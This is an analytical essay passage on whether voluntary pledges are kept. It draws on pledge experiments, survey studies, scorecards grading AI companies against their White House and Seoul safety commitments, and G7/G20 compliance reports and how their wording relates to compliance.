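The players first proposed group targets, and the median became the target. They then pledged individual amounts and contributed in two stages. Neither the target nor the pledges were binding, and everyone could see all the figures. In three of the four versions, players also graded one another from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), either after the pledges, between the two contribution stages, or at the end. The grades did not affect anyone's payment.

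Players who knew that grading would take place after the pledges or at the end proposed group targets about 13 chips higher than players without review. Pledges were also higher in all three review versions, although some of these differences were only weakly significant. The higher targets seem to have raised pledges, since players pledged more when their group had set a higher target.

Contributions changed much less. They fell short of pledges in every version, and grading before or midway through the contributions did not significantly change them. With grading at the end, average contributions were 19 per cent higher than without review, and the average risk of the €20 loss fell from 84 to 62 per cent. That would be a useful improvement, but the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.112). With only nine or ten groups in each version, the experiment may have been too small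 to detect a worthwhile effect.

The grades depended heavily on timing. Before anyone had contributed, players who pledged more got better grades. Midway through, only contributions mattered. At the end, among players who had contributed the same amount, those who had pledged more got worse grades, because the others could see the shortfall. Players also consistently graded themselves more generously than their peers graded them. If reviewers of AI pledges behave similarly, a review at signing will reward big promises, and a later one will reward what companies have done.

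Low pledges almost always led to low contributions, but high pledges led to both high and low ones. Barrett and Dannenberg found that the outcome depended on how many players free-rode in the first stage. The 11 most successful groups had only one free-rider in total, while the six least successful averaged 1.66 per group. Players who had been willing to cooperate gave less in the second stage after seeing others hold back.

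### How the public reacts to broken pledges

Governments also answer to voters, whom survey experiments can study more directly. In *International commitments and domestic opinion*, Tingley and Tomz (2020) asked 2,230 American adults to imagine that the United States had either stayed out of the Paris climate agreement or joined it and pledged to cut carbon emissions by 25 per cent. Respondents then chose between a 25 per cent cut costing households $32 a month and a 10 per cent cut costing $10. The share preferring the larger cut was 36 per cent without the pledge and 65 per cent with it. Support rose among Democrats, independents and Republicans.

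Some respondents also read that the agreement had no legal or economic penalties, but this made no difference to their answers. They may have already assumed it, or thought a country should keep its word regardless. However, respondents were told which policies would honour the pledge and which would violate it, and voters who have to find that out for themselves may react less.

A follow-up with 1,248 people varied the size of the pledge. When the government had promised only a 10 per cent cut, 28 per cent of participants preferred a 25 per cent cut to a 10 per cent one, fewer than with no pledge. A small promise can therefore reduce support for a stronger policy by making a modest one look sufficient. Support for the larger cut was also lower with a 30 per cent pledge (57 per cent) than with a 25 per cent pledge, perhaps because both policies then broke the promise.

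In *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, Tingley and Tomz (2022) asked 2,884 Americans to judge a government that had pledged a 25 per cent cut. Half also read that many foreign countries had said the US should be ashamed of itself.

| What the government did | Approval without foreign criticism | Approval with foreign criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Passed no new laws | 17% | 16% |
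| Cut emissions by 5% | 64% | 42% |
| Cut emissions by 25%, as promised | 73% | 70% |

When no one criticized it, a government that made a 5 per cent cut, a fifth of what it had promised, got most of the approval it would have got for keeping the whole promise. Criticism took away much of that approval, lowering it by 22 points. The loss was only 8 points when the government admitted that its critics were right and promised to do more. Denouncing foreign meddling did little to reduce the loss.

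These figures do not isolate the effect of breaking a promise. Every respondent read about a government that had made the pledge, and the critics attacked the 5 per cent cut both for being small and for breaking a promise, so some of the lost approval may reflect a wish for stronger climate policy. The 2020 experiment isolates the effect better because some of its respondents read about a government that had made no promise.

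The public may care less about other countries' failures than the Magdeburg players did about each other's. In *Commitment-Failures Are Unlikely to Undermine Public Support for the Paris Agreement*, Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer surveyed about 3,000 people in each of China and the United States. Respondents had strong views on how much other countries should contribute, but learning that others had fallen short was unlikely to turn them against the agreement. However, the respondents had no money at stake, whereas the Magdeburg players lost money when others free-rode.

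### From student players to firms and states

In the Santa Barbara experiment, a student in role B who broke a promise gained $4. Companies may have millions or billions at stake, so the share of students who kept their word can't be used to predict the share of companies that will. The direction of an effect is more likely to apply to companies than its size.

The trust games suggest changing the simple model in which a company keeps a promise if doing so costs no more than its expected loss from exposure. The students faced almost no risk of exposure, and many still gave up money to keep a promise. People apparently put some value on keeping their word, but the experiments don't show whether that value grows with the stakes. If it doesn't, it might be enough to persuade a company to publish a promised report, but it won't persuade one to give up its lead over a rival.

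Organisations also split up the making and keeping of a promise, which a student in an experiment does alone. One person signs a pledge, others decide whether to fund it, and a board can replace them all. Many corporate pledges use text that the companies negotiated with a government or with one another, so they are more like the ready-made promises in *Broken Promises* than the personal messages that worked well in the 2006 study.

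Barrett and Dannenberg's players could count one another's chips, but outsiders can't measure a company's safety work so easily, so review would probably be less effective for AI than it was in the laboratory. On the other hand, a company might lose staff or contracts after a bad review, whereas the players' grades had no consequences.

The survey experiments are more informative about elected governments than about companies, because they sampled the kind of people who vote. Some evidence about governments also comes from insiders. UC San Diego's *Naming and Shaming Can Be Effective to Get Countries to Act* describes a survey of people involved in climate policy decisions, in which 77 per cent supported using the Paris Agreement's reporting system to compare countries' efforts, and 57 per cent expected such comparisons to substantially affect their own country's performance. These respondents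 know their governments far better than students do, but they were forecasting, and people who work on climate policy may be inclined to think that international pressure works.

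## Scorecards of what AI companies did

Graders of AI companies have to work out what a promise required, then look for evidence that the company may never have published. This is harder than in a laboratory experiment, where the experimenter decides what counts as keeping a promise and can see whether a player kept it. Graders have mostly focused on two sets of promises, the White House commitments of 2023 and the Seoul commitments of 2024.

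### Thirty tests for eight promises

The most thorough scorecard is Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments, in which they scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators. They took the wording of the indicators directly from the commitments, with two to seven for each commitment. They used only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, gathering the main documents by hand and finding others with Perplexity, an AI search engine. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship.

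Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (75.6 per cent), well above the roughly 50 per cent expected if both had awarded points at random at the study's average rate. The whole team then settled the other 117. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the wording of the commitments.

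The seventh commitment includes "empowering trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with abuse of a product, but doesn't explain what would empower them. Wang and colleagues therefore had to add two conditions. A company had to identify such a team explicitly, and its documents had to show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to address risks. Adobe described an AI ethics engineering team and some of its work but scored zero because it gave no clear evidence of the team's power. Amazon scored zero because it described only staff training on matters such as fairness and privacy. Only Google and Inflection passed. Both included trust and safety assessments in their pre-launch process and let their teams use a full range of tools to block malicious users. The 14 companies that failed included OpenAI and Anthropic. More companies would probably have passed if the researchers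 had asked only whether they had such a team.

They were more lenient elsewhere, and gave credit for a constructive step even if the company also did something that undermined it. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

The average score was 53.3 per cent. OpenAI came top with 25 of the 30 points (83.3 per cent) and Apple came last with four (13.3 per cent), though Apple had only five months between signing and the cut-off. The averages for the eight commitments differed even more than those for most companies:

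| Commitment | Average score | Companies with full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling AI-made audio and images | 92% | 14 |
| Public reporting | 64% | 1 |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | 1 |
| Sharing information on risks | 53% | 2 |
| Testing models by attacking them (red-teaming) | 35% | 2 |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% | 0 |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 3 |
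| Securing model weights | 23% | 1 |

The last row, on protecting model weights, has the lowest average whichever of the study's two figures is used. Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. The abstract gives an average of 17 per cent, which most readers will have seen, but the body of the paper gives 22.9 per cent. With three indicators and 16 companies, there were 48 possible points. In the score table, Palantir has three points, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have two each, and Amazon and Google have one each, for a total of 11, or 22.9 per cent. Without Palantir's three points the total is eight, or 16.7 per cent, which explains the abstract's figure. It also explains why the text counts 11 companies at zero and none with full marks, whereas the table has ten at zero and Palantir with a perfect score. The study's overall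 average of 53.3 per cent includes Palantir's points, so 22.9 per cent is the figure consistent with it.

### Why some companies scored higher

The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models. They averaged 74.4 per cent, against 40.7 per cent for the other ten companies. Membership itself earned points on two indicators, because Wang and colleagues accepted it as evidence that a company shared information with other companies and belonged to a body that shared information about risks. Without those two indicators, the gap is still about 30 percentage points, down from about 34.

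Early signatories also scored higher. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 per cent, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6 per cent. This is almost the same comparison as the one between Forum members and other companies, since the July group consisted of the six Forum members and Inflection. Inflection scored 36.7 per cent, below the September average, which suggests that signing early made little difference by itself, although this is only one company.

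Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence before the cut-off, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If they are right, much of the gap would exist even if neither group had signed. The study measured compliance only once, after the companies had signed, so it cannot separate the effect of signing from that of existing practices.

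### Empty passes and silent zeros

The score for labelling reached 92 per cent partly because eight of the 16 companies made no audio or image models and so passed automatically. Amazon's models did make images, but it got its point for labelling audio because its flagship Nova models produced no audio. Leaving out the 32 points those eight companies received for labelling lowers the study's overall average from 53.3 to 50 per cent.

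*International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, repeated the ranking without this caveat. It described a study, evidently this one, as finding that companies showed the "highest commitment" to measures such as watermarking. The ranking still holds after the correction, since the eight companies that did make audio or image models averaged about 84 per cent. Most of those eight sit on the steering committee of an industry coalition that sets standards for labelling content, so they may have had commercial reasons to do this work anyway.

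Some companies scored zero on things they had done because they disclosed too little about them. Adobe tests its Firefly image generator by attacking it, but scored zero for internal red-teaming because it had not explained which risks it tests for. Amazon described its red-teaming methods but not the results, so it got no point for reporting on adversarial tests. Secrecy about how model weights are protected is easier to defend, but each of the three security points went to at least one company, so some disclosure was evidently possible.

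Companies' own accounts of their compliance aren't conclusive either. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its "bug bounty" programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, but didn't say that the programme covered its AI systems. In 2024 *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six answered. The magazine found progress on red-teaming and watermarking but less on information sharing and outside reporting, which broadly agrees with the scorecard. This makes it less likely that companies scored zero only because they hadn't disclosed what they had done, although the answers were brief and self-reported.

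A company can get a zero despite a real effort, or a one for a weak effort. Transformer's first-anniversary report on the commitments, *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, quoted the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman as saying that the promise about bug bounties was so vague that a programme excluding many problems with models "arguably complies". Google's, Microsoft's and Meta's programmes excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. A few months later, Wang and colleagues still gave all three companies the point for including AI systems in their bounties.

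### Which companies published a safety framework

The central Seoul promise, to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, is easier to check. The summit opened on 10 February 2025, and the Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit, graded all 16 original signatories that month. According to its press release, published by Journal of Cyber Policy as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), ten had failed to fulfil every component of the promise. Six got an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. The Midas Project also found the danger thresholds vague at every company, including those that had published on time.

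METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps a simpler record of which frameworks exist. An earlier version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed 11. By December 2025 Nvidia had published one too, which brought the total to 12 of the 20 companies that had by then signed:

| Status, December 2025 | Signed in May 2024 | Signed in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
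| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung | |
| Published nothing | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, MiniMax |

IBM summarised its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR counts neither document as a framework for severe risks.

The total doesn't seem to have risen since. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no published framework in June 2026. METR had not revised its count by November 2026, so it could be missing a framework that one of the smaller signatories published during the year. On the available evidence, though, eight of the 20 companies had still not kept the promise more than 20 months after the deadline. Mistral has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which may oblige it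 to give a framework to regulators, but it would still have to publish one to meet the Seoul commitment.

The Midas Project counted ten failures among the original 16 companies, whereas only six of the 16 are missing from METR's list of published frameworks. The counts differ partly because they were made at different times and partly because the two organisations used different criteria. The Midas Project failed Meta and xAI for not meeting every component, while METR lists both because they published frameworks, although xAI's was at first only a draft.

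### Whether a framework with escape clauses counts

The Seoul signatories also promised to stop if they could not keep a model's risks below their own thresholds. According to AGORA's copy of the text, "it should be possible to assess" whether a model has crossed a threshold.

Half of the 12 published frameworks leave out at least part of the promise to stop. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found conditions for halting a model's deployment in nine of them and conditions for halting its development in eight. Only Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had both, and Cohere had neither. By this test, fewer than a third of the 20 signatories had published a framework that addressed both parts of the promise.

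*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined how firm these conditions were by scoring the same 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from nuclear power, aviation and finance. The scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that copied the best practice from each of its peers would have scored 54 per cent. A low score is not in itself evidence of a broken promise, because the scores measure what the companies wrote, not what they did, and the companies had not promised at Seoul to meet the standards of industries such as nuclear power.

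The criterion closest to the Seoul wording is whether a company will pause development if its safeguards fall short. No framework got more than half marks on it. OpenAI would "halt further development" at its highest level of danger, but did not say whether it would withdraw a model already in use. Meta would stop only if a model could "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model that made one easier might not count. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system".

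Some frameworks also make safeguards depend on what competitors do. Stelling and colleagues quote a clause in which Anthropic said it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer reached the same dangerous capability without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add little to the total risk. OpenAI had a similar clause. Google said in the version of its framework in place at the Paris summit that its adoption of the measures "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Meta promised to protect the most dangerous models from theft only as far as was "commercially practicable".

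A company could defend such clauses under the Seoul text, which lets each signatory choose its own thresholds and base them on any "relevant risk factors". A threshold that measures only the risk a company adds to what its rivals have already released arguably qualifies. The defense is weaker for a clause that keeps the threshold but lets the company exceed it, because the Seoul promise not to deploy has no exception for competition. The defense fails for wording such as "may" or "as appropriate", because outsiders can't tell when a company has violated it.

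A company whose framework contains these clauses has therefore kept its promise to publish but, at best, only partly kept its promise to stop. If it claims that the framework fulfils its Seoul commitments in full, it is reinterpreting them. This is true even if the company has never used an escape clause, because the Seoul signatories promised to set out in advance what they would do.

### Grades for safety as a whole

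The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, takes a broader approach. In the summer 2026 edition of its index, seven outside experts graded nine companies, using evidence on 37 indicators in six domains:

- Risk assessment: 6 indicators
- Current harms: 9 indicators
- Safety frameworks: 4 indicators
- Existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities): 4 indicators
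- Governance and accountability: 4 indicators
- Information sharing: 10 indicators

Institute staff collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent a survey to the nine companies, five of which answered. The reviewers then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The institute converted the grades to a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A), averaged them within each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores. The table below compares the results with those in the previous winter's edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), and with each company's record on the Seoul promise to publish.

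| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Safety frameworks grade, 2026 | Seoul promise to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | B- | Published |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | C+ | Published |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | C | Published |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | C- | Published |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | D- | Signed, not published |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | D- | Never signed |
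| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | D | Published |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | F | Never signed |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | F | Signed, not published |

These grades are a poor measure of whether companies keep their word, as the last two columns show. Z.ai promised a framework and did not publish one, while Alibaba Cloud never promised one, and both got a D-. Mistral and DeepSeek differ in the same way, and both got an F. That is reasonable for judging how safely a company behaves, since the framework is missing whether or not it was promised. But only one of the 37 indicators tracks the Seoul commitments, and it is in a different domain, among the ten on information sharing. The reviewers did discuss broken or weakened promises in their comments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took its headline from their complaint that four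 leading companies had watered down pledges to pause.

Small changes between editions mean little. OpenAI's grade dropped because its average fell by 0.03, though the text of the 2026 index still lists it as a C+. The institute also added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and one reviewer. xAI's fall from 1.17 to 0.65 is too large to dismiss, and the reviewers cited serious faults, including gaps in its testing and reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of minors. But xAI also did not answer the survey, for the first time since the first edition, so missing information may explain part of its fall.

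The Future of Life Institute left the security of model weights out of its index because companies rarely disclose enough to judge it, whereas Wang and colleagues scored undisclosed security as zero. Leaving it out avoids penalizing companies for prudent secrecy, but the grades then don't cover a promise that all the White House signatories made. The institute also acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' statements and has to assume they are true. For instance, Anthropic reported in the survey that it had fully implemented most of the policies in its framework, and the institute recorded the framework as "substantially implemented" in the index.

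The index is harder to check than the White House scorecard. Wang and colleagues published a reason for every score and how often their scorers agreed, but the institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a C reflects consensus or a split between an A and an F. Two of the indicators also record whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed the institute's October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely, though a company could decline both without breaking any promise.

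Mistral, which came last, disagrees most strongly with the index's premises. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has said that warnings about extreme risks are often "distraction tactics", and that large companies use exaggerated fears to lobby for rules that would shut out smaller competitors. If he is right, Mistral loses marks across the whole existential safety domain for rejecting a theory. But removing that domain would leave its average at about 0.4, still an F, partly because its models did badly on ordinary safety benchmarks. His scepticism also doesn't excuse the lack of a safety framework, because Mistral signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 and could have published one explaining why it thinks its models are far from any dangerous threshold.

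## Scorecards of governments, and which wordings go with failure

Governments have a much longer graded record than AI companies. The G7, whose members are seven rich democracies and the European Union, has made non-binding promises at yearly summits since 1975. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto has graded a selection of these promises every year since 1996. A sister group grades the promises of the G20, which also includes large emerging economies such as China, India and Brazil. The two groups have graded enough promises to test whether promises with certain wordings fail more often.

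### How the Toronto graders score a summit

The graders follow the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026). They first split a summit's declarations into separate commitments. A passage counts only if it is specific enough to measure, concerns future action and commits the members themselves, so "we will" usually qualifies and "we welcome" does not. By this count, G7 leaders made 148 commitments at their 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada. Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen's *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (2026) grades 20 of them.

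The graders choose the 20 promises for their importance and to cover a range of subjects, but they may also consider whether members can comply within a year, whether reliable information exists and whether scoring rules would be easy to write. These practical criteria probably bias the sample towards promises that governments can keep.

Each member gets +1 for full or nearly full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or acting against the promise. A member also gets −1 if the graders exhaust their sources and find no evidence either way. The group averages the members' scores and converts the average *s* to a percentage:

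100 × (*s* + 1) / 2

For example, G7 leaders promised in 2025 to sustain investment in programmes that help small and medium-sized firms adopt AI. Six members got +1, while Japan and the United States got 0. The average is 6/8, or +0.75, which converts to 87.5 per cent. The group reports it as 88 per cent.

This formula gives half credit for partial compliance, so a summit whose members all got 0 on every promise would still score 50 per cent. The 20 promises of 2025 produced 160 scores: 106 of +1, 45 of 0 and nine of −1. The group reports average compliance of 80 per cent, but members complied fully in only 66 per cent of cases. The G20 usually does worse. Its members averaged 70 per cent on 13 promises from 2024, according to the G20 Research Group's *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report*. The G7 averaged 92 per cent on its promises of that year, though the G20 graders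 allowed only about six months for compliance.

These scores measure compliance, and a promise can score well without having had any effect. A government that ratified a treaty years ago gets +1 for a new promise to ratify it, as long as it doesn't withdraw. A government that fulfils a promise by chance can also get +1, because the graders don't require proof that the promise caused the action.

### High scores for AI

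The table lists the graded G7 promises that dealt most directly with AI.

| Summit | Promise | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Promote training and reskilling for new jobs | 75% |
| 2019 | Continue to explore ways to share AI research and good practice | 100% |
| 2021 | Aim to rally partners around an open and human-centred approach to AI | 94% |
| 2023 | Have ministers set up the Hiroshima AI process, for talks on generative AI, by the end of the year | 100% |
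| 2024 | Work to ensure that AI fosters inclusiveness and equal opportunities at work | 94% |
| 2025 | Sustain investment in AI adoption by small and medium-sized firms | 88% |
| 2025 | Adopt AI to help build secure, resilient and affordable energy systems and supply chains | 88% |

In *G7 AI Governance* (Kirton, 2025), John Kirton, the group's director, averaged the first four scores at 92 per cent and concluded that governments do at home what their leaders promise together. Four promises are weak support for that conclusion, since leaders had made 32 about AI at those summits. Compliance looks no better than usual when promises on digital technology are included. Scott, in *G7 France*, a collection of essays for the 2026 summit, put average compliance at 74 per cent for 22 promises on AI and digital technology, against 78 per cent for all subjects. Her averages for individual members work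 out nearer 77 per cent, which is still no higher than the figure for all subjects.

The scoring rules also make some of these promises easy to keep. For the 2024 promise on AI at work, Rudolph and MacKellar's *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (2025) takes its definitions of "foster", "inclusive" and "opportunities" from dictionaries and requires "at least four strong actions" for a score of +1. One to three earned a 0. Funding research on how AI will change jobs counted as a strong action, and so did adding AI to school curricula. Most rich countries take several such steps in a normal year, whether or not their leaders have promised to. France fell short of four, and every other member got +1. The resulting score of 94 per cent was barely above the average for that summit.

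In 2025, leaders made some AI promises that would have been easier to check. They said they would publish a blueprint for AI adoption by small firms and a toolkit for organisations that deploy AI, and they told ministers to deliver a work plan on AI and energy before the end of the year. The group graded none of these. Instead, it graded the general promise to adopt AI in energy systems, which was in the same passage as the work plan but harder to test. Kirton noted that energy ministers issued the plan at a meeting in Toronto on 30 and 31 October. The G7 therefore kept that promise two months early.

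### The roadmap that arrived early and scored 31 per cent

The lowest score of 2025 went to the G7's promise of a specific document, "a roadmap to promote standards-based markets for critical minerals", the raw materials that industries such as electronics and defence depend on. The roadmap would set minimum criteria for these markets, and members would evaluate the likely effects on trade and prices. Argus Media's *G7 sets strategy for critical minerals supply* (2025) reports that leaders wanted the roadmap by the end of the year.

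The G7's *Roadmap to Promote Standards-based Markets for Critical Minerals* (2025) came out on 31 October. Yet the promise scored 25 per cent at the end of December and 31 per cent the following June. In the final report, no member got +1; Canada, Italy, Britain, the United States and the EU got 0, and France, Germany and Japan got −1.

All eight members issued the same document, so the graders must have scored Canada higher than Germany because of what each did separately. The G7 Research Group's *G7 France* describes the promise as "to establish standards-based markets", which is a far larger task than writing a roadmap.

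The G7 partly kept this promise as originally worded. The roadmap came out early and lists what the criteria must cover, from labour rights to the handling of mining waste. But it leaves members to develop the criteria later with industry and others, and it does not evaluate market effects. If all eight members had been given 0 for this partial success, the score would have been 50 per cent. The 31 per cent score is therefore poor evidence that governments fail to produce the documents they promise.

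### Strong verbs, dates and money

The largest study of wording is by Rapson and Kirton, in *AI for Global Governance*. They used 5,994 assessments of G7 members and 7,940 of G20 members, each covering one member's record on one promise. A regression then estimated how far each feature of a promise or summit went with compliance. Their main results on wording come from the G20 data:

| Feature of the G20 promise | Reported change | Chance of full compliance, starting from 54% |
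|---|---|---|
| Stronger binding language | +37% | 62% |
| Multi-year timeframe | −37% | 43% |
| Mentions a date | −40% | 41% |
| Mentions a sum of money | −55% | 35% |

Rapson and Kirton describe the changes in the middle column as changes in probability, but they must be changes in odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. For the G7, for instance, they report a 166 per cent increase for promises on social policy. G7 members fully met 62 per cent of promises overall, and a probability of 62 per cent cannot rise by 166 per cent without exceeding 100 per cent.

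The right-hand column shows the resulting probability for a typical G20 promise. Members fully met 54 per cent of these promises, which is odds of 54 to 46, or 1.17. A date multiplies the odds by 0.6, to 0.70, which is a probability of 41 per cent. The drop from 54 to 41 per cent is substantial, but smaller than the drop to 32 per cent that comes from wrongly taking 40 per cent off the probability itself.

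Abbott and colleagues distinguish between obligation and precision. In the G20 data, commitments whose verbs expressed stronger obligation had higher compliance, while those that were more precise about time and money had lower compliance. The second result is surprising because theories of compliance suggest that deadlines and clear terms should help.

The result is also weak. All the features together, including economic conditions and the type of summit, explained only 7.3 per cent of the variation in G7 compliance and 8.3 per cent in the G20. The measure used, McFadden's pseudo-R², tends to run lower than the ordinary R², but wording still explains little of the variation. When Rapson and Kirton tested a regression on cases that had not been used to fit it, it predicted 67 per cent of them correctly. Guessing "complied" every time would have been right in 62 per cent of G7 cases.

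A different method, which combines 500 decision trees, reached 88 per cent accuracy for the G7 and 86 per cent for the G20. It can reach that accuracy by learning which members do badly on which subjects, so the result does not show that particular words matter. The sample is also effectively smaller than 7,940 assessments, because all G20 members sign the same text. With about 20 members, the assessments cover roughly 400 promises whose wording can differ.

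Evidence from the G7 does not show the same harm from deadlines. Rapson and Kirton report effects of dates and money only for the G20. Pirzada, in *G7 France*, reports that climate promises with a one-year or multi-year deadline averaged 76 per cent, close to the G7's average of 78 per cent for all subjects. Dobson, also in *G7 France*, reports that development promises with a one-year timetable averaged 90 per cent. These simple averages do not account for other differences between the promises, so they are weak evidence that deadlines help. The length of a deadline may matter more than its presence. A one-year deadline often goes with a task that officials can finish in a year, such as a report, while a target for 2030 may depend on several future governments.

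The evidence that promises with strong verbs are better kept is weaker than it first appears. *Ambition-Adjusted G7 Commitments and Compliance* (Kirton, 2026) classes promises to do more than before, with verbs such as "implement" or "dismantle", as ambitious. Promises to "continue", "support" or "reaffirm" are not. Of the promises graded from the 1996 summit, the 12 ambitious ones averaged 78 per cent compliance and the nine others 60. But two of those nine, on United Nations resolutions against Iraq and Libya and on support for a Korean energy project, scored only 25 per cent each. The other seven averaged 70.

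For 2025, Kirton reported a much wider gap, 78 per cent against 35, using scores from December. Most of the gap comes from his formula, which halved the scores of the less ambitious promises to penalise them, as the Global Governance Program's manual explains. Without the halving, their average is about 70 per cent.

The minerals promise, which scored 25 per cent, was one of the eight in the weaker group because his list of weak phrases includes "develop a roadmap". The other seven averaged about 76 per cent, almost the same as the ambitious promises. But an older list in the same manual classes "will" as strongly binding, which would put "we will develop a roadmap" in the stronger group. Moving that one promise would lower the stronger group's average to about 74 per cent, and weak verbs would then appear to do better.

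### Why precise promises score worse

Suppose eight governments raise their spending on AI training by 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 per cent. If they had promised to "support AI training", graders would probably accept any increase. Seven governments would get +1 and one would get −1, for a score of 88 per cent. If they had promised a 10 per cent increase, three would get +1, four would get 0 and one would get −1. The same conduct would then score 63 per cent.

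Now suppose the precise promise leads each government to spend three percentage points more than it otherwise would have. Four governments reach the target and four fall short, so the score is 75 per cent. That is still 13 points below the score for a vague promise that changed nothing, even though the precise promise raised every government's spending.

The grading rules produce this difference. If G20 members promise in 2020 to raise $100 billion by 2025, the Global Governance Program tells graders to expect $20 billion in the first year and to work out each member's fair share, so a member can miss its figure by a known amount. For the promise on AI at work, any four strong actions would be enough. Large governments take so many actions relevant to a broad promise that the program's manual lets graders stop listing them after about eight, if those are enough for full compliance. It gives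 the example of a grader who finds 36 relevant actions by the United States. When a promise names a single action and the government never takes it, a grader has far less other evidence to count toward compliance.

Numbers can also raise the standard for a weakly worded promise. In 2011, G8 leaders (the G7 and Russia) noted that their foreign aid had grown from $82.55 billion to $89.25 billion in a year, then said they would "strive to maintain our efforts". Under the manual, this counts as a promise by each member to raise its aid by another 8.1 per cent. Without the two figures, a grader could have accepted an unchanged aid budget.

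The visibility of failure is only part of the explanation, because promises with dates and sums of money often require governments to do more. A government can usually "promote" something with the programmes it already has, but new money has to come from another budget or from taxpayers, and a legislature may refuse it. This fits the depth argument that shallow promises are easier to keep. Rapson and Kirton's regression accounts for a promise's subject and the strength of its language, but it does not measure how far the promise departs from what members would have done anyway.

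Verbs are a poor substitute for such a measure, because a strong verb in front of a vague aim can make a promise look more ambitious without requiring much of anyone. Kirton classed 14 of the 15 promises from the first summit in 1975 as ambitious, compared with 51 per cent of those from 1996. But one of the 14, that the members were "determined to overcome high unemployment", set no target or deadline.

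Leaders may also demand deadlines where they already expect trouble, such as from a partner who has delayed before, and see less need for them when they trust one another to act. Dated promises would then fail more often than undated ones, even if every deadline made compliance more likely.

The published figures cannot show how much each of these explanations contributes. A fair test would compare promises that require the same amount of change and judge them all against the same standard. Since the graders write a separate standard for each promise, the G20 result does not refute the theory that precision helps when the amount of change required is the same. The high score for AI promises does not support the theory either, because most of those promises were vague.

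### Choosing words by their compliance rate

Rapson and Kirton have turned their models into free online simulators. A user enters the features of a draft promise, and the simulator estimates how likely each member is to comply. Rapson and Kirton intend summit organisers to use these estimates to find members that need help and, while leaders are still together, to plan how to meet a difficult promise.

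An official could also use a simulator to improve a summit's record on paper. Removing a stated sum of money from an otherwise typical G20 promise would, on these figures, raise the expected rate of full compliance from 35 to 54 per cent. But the governments might then spend less, and outsiders would find it harder to notice. A ministry that rewarded its negotiators for high compliance would encourage them to leave such sums out.

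Rapson and Kirton's simulation-based predictions include a list of the 20 promises from the G20's 2023 New Delhi summit that members seemed least likely to keep. Only three name a year, so dates are not the main warning sign here either. Most of the others are general promises on trade and international cooperation, such as one to "reduce the cost of doing business". Officials who avoided deadlines but still made general promises like these would not have solved the problem.

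The odds of compliance were 55 per cent higher when G20 ministers had met before the summit. Of the features they studied, Rapson and Kirton consider strong language and meetings on the same subject as the commitment the most plausible causes of better compliance. Meetings let officials exchange information and coordinate their policies. Adding a meeting takes little effort, but ministers are more likely to meet about subjects on which their governments already plan to act, so a meeting on a neglected subject might raise the odds by less than 55 per cent.

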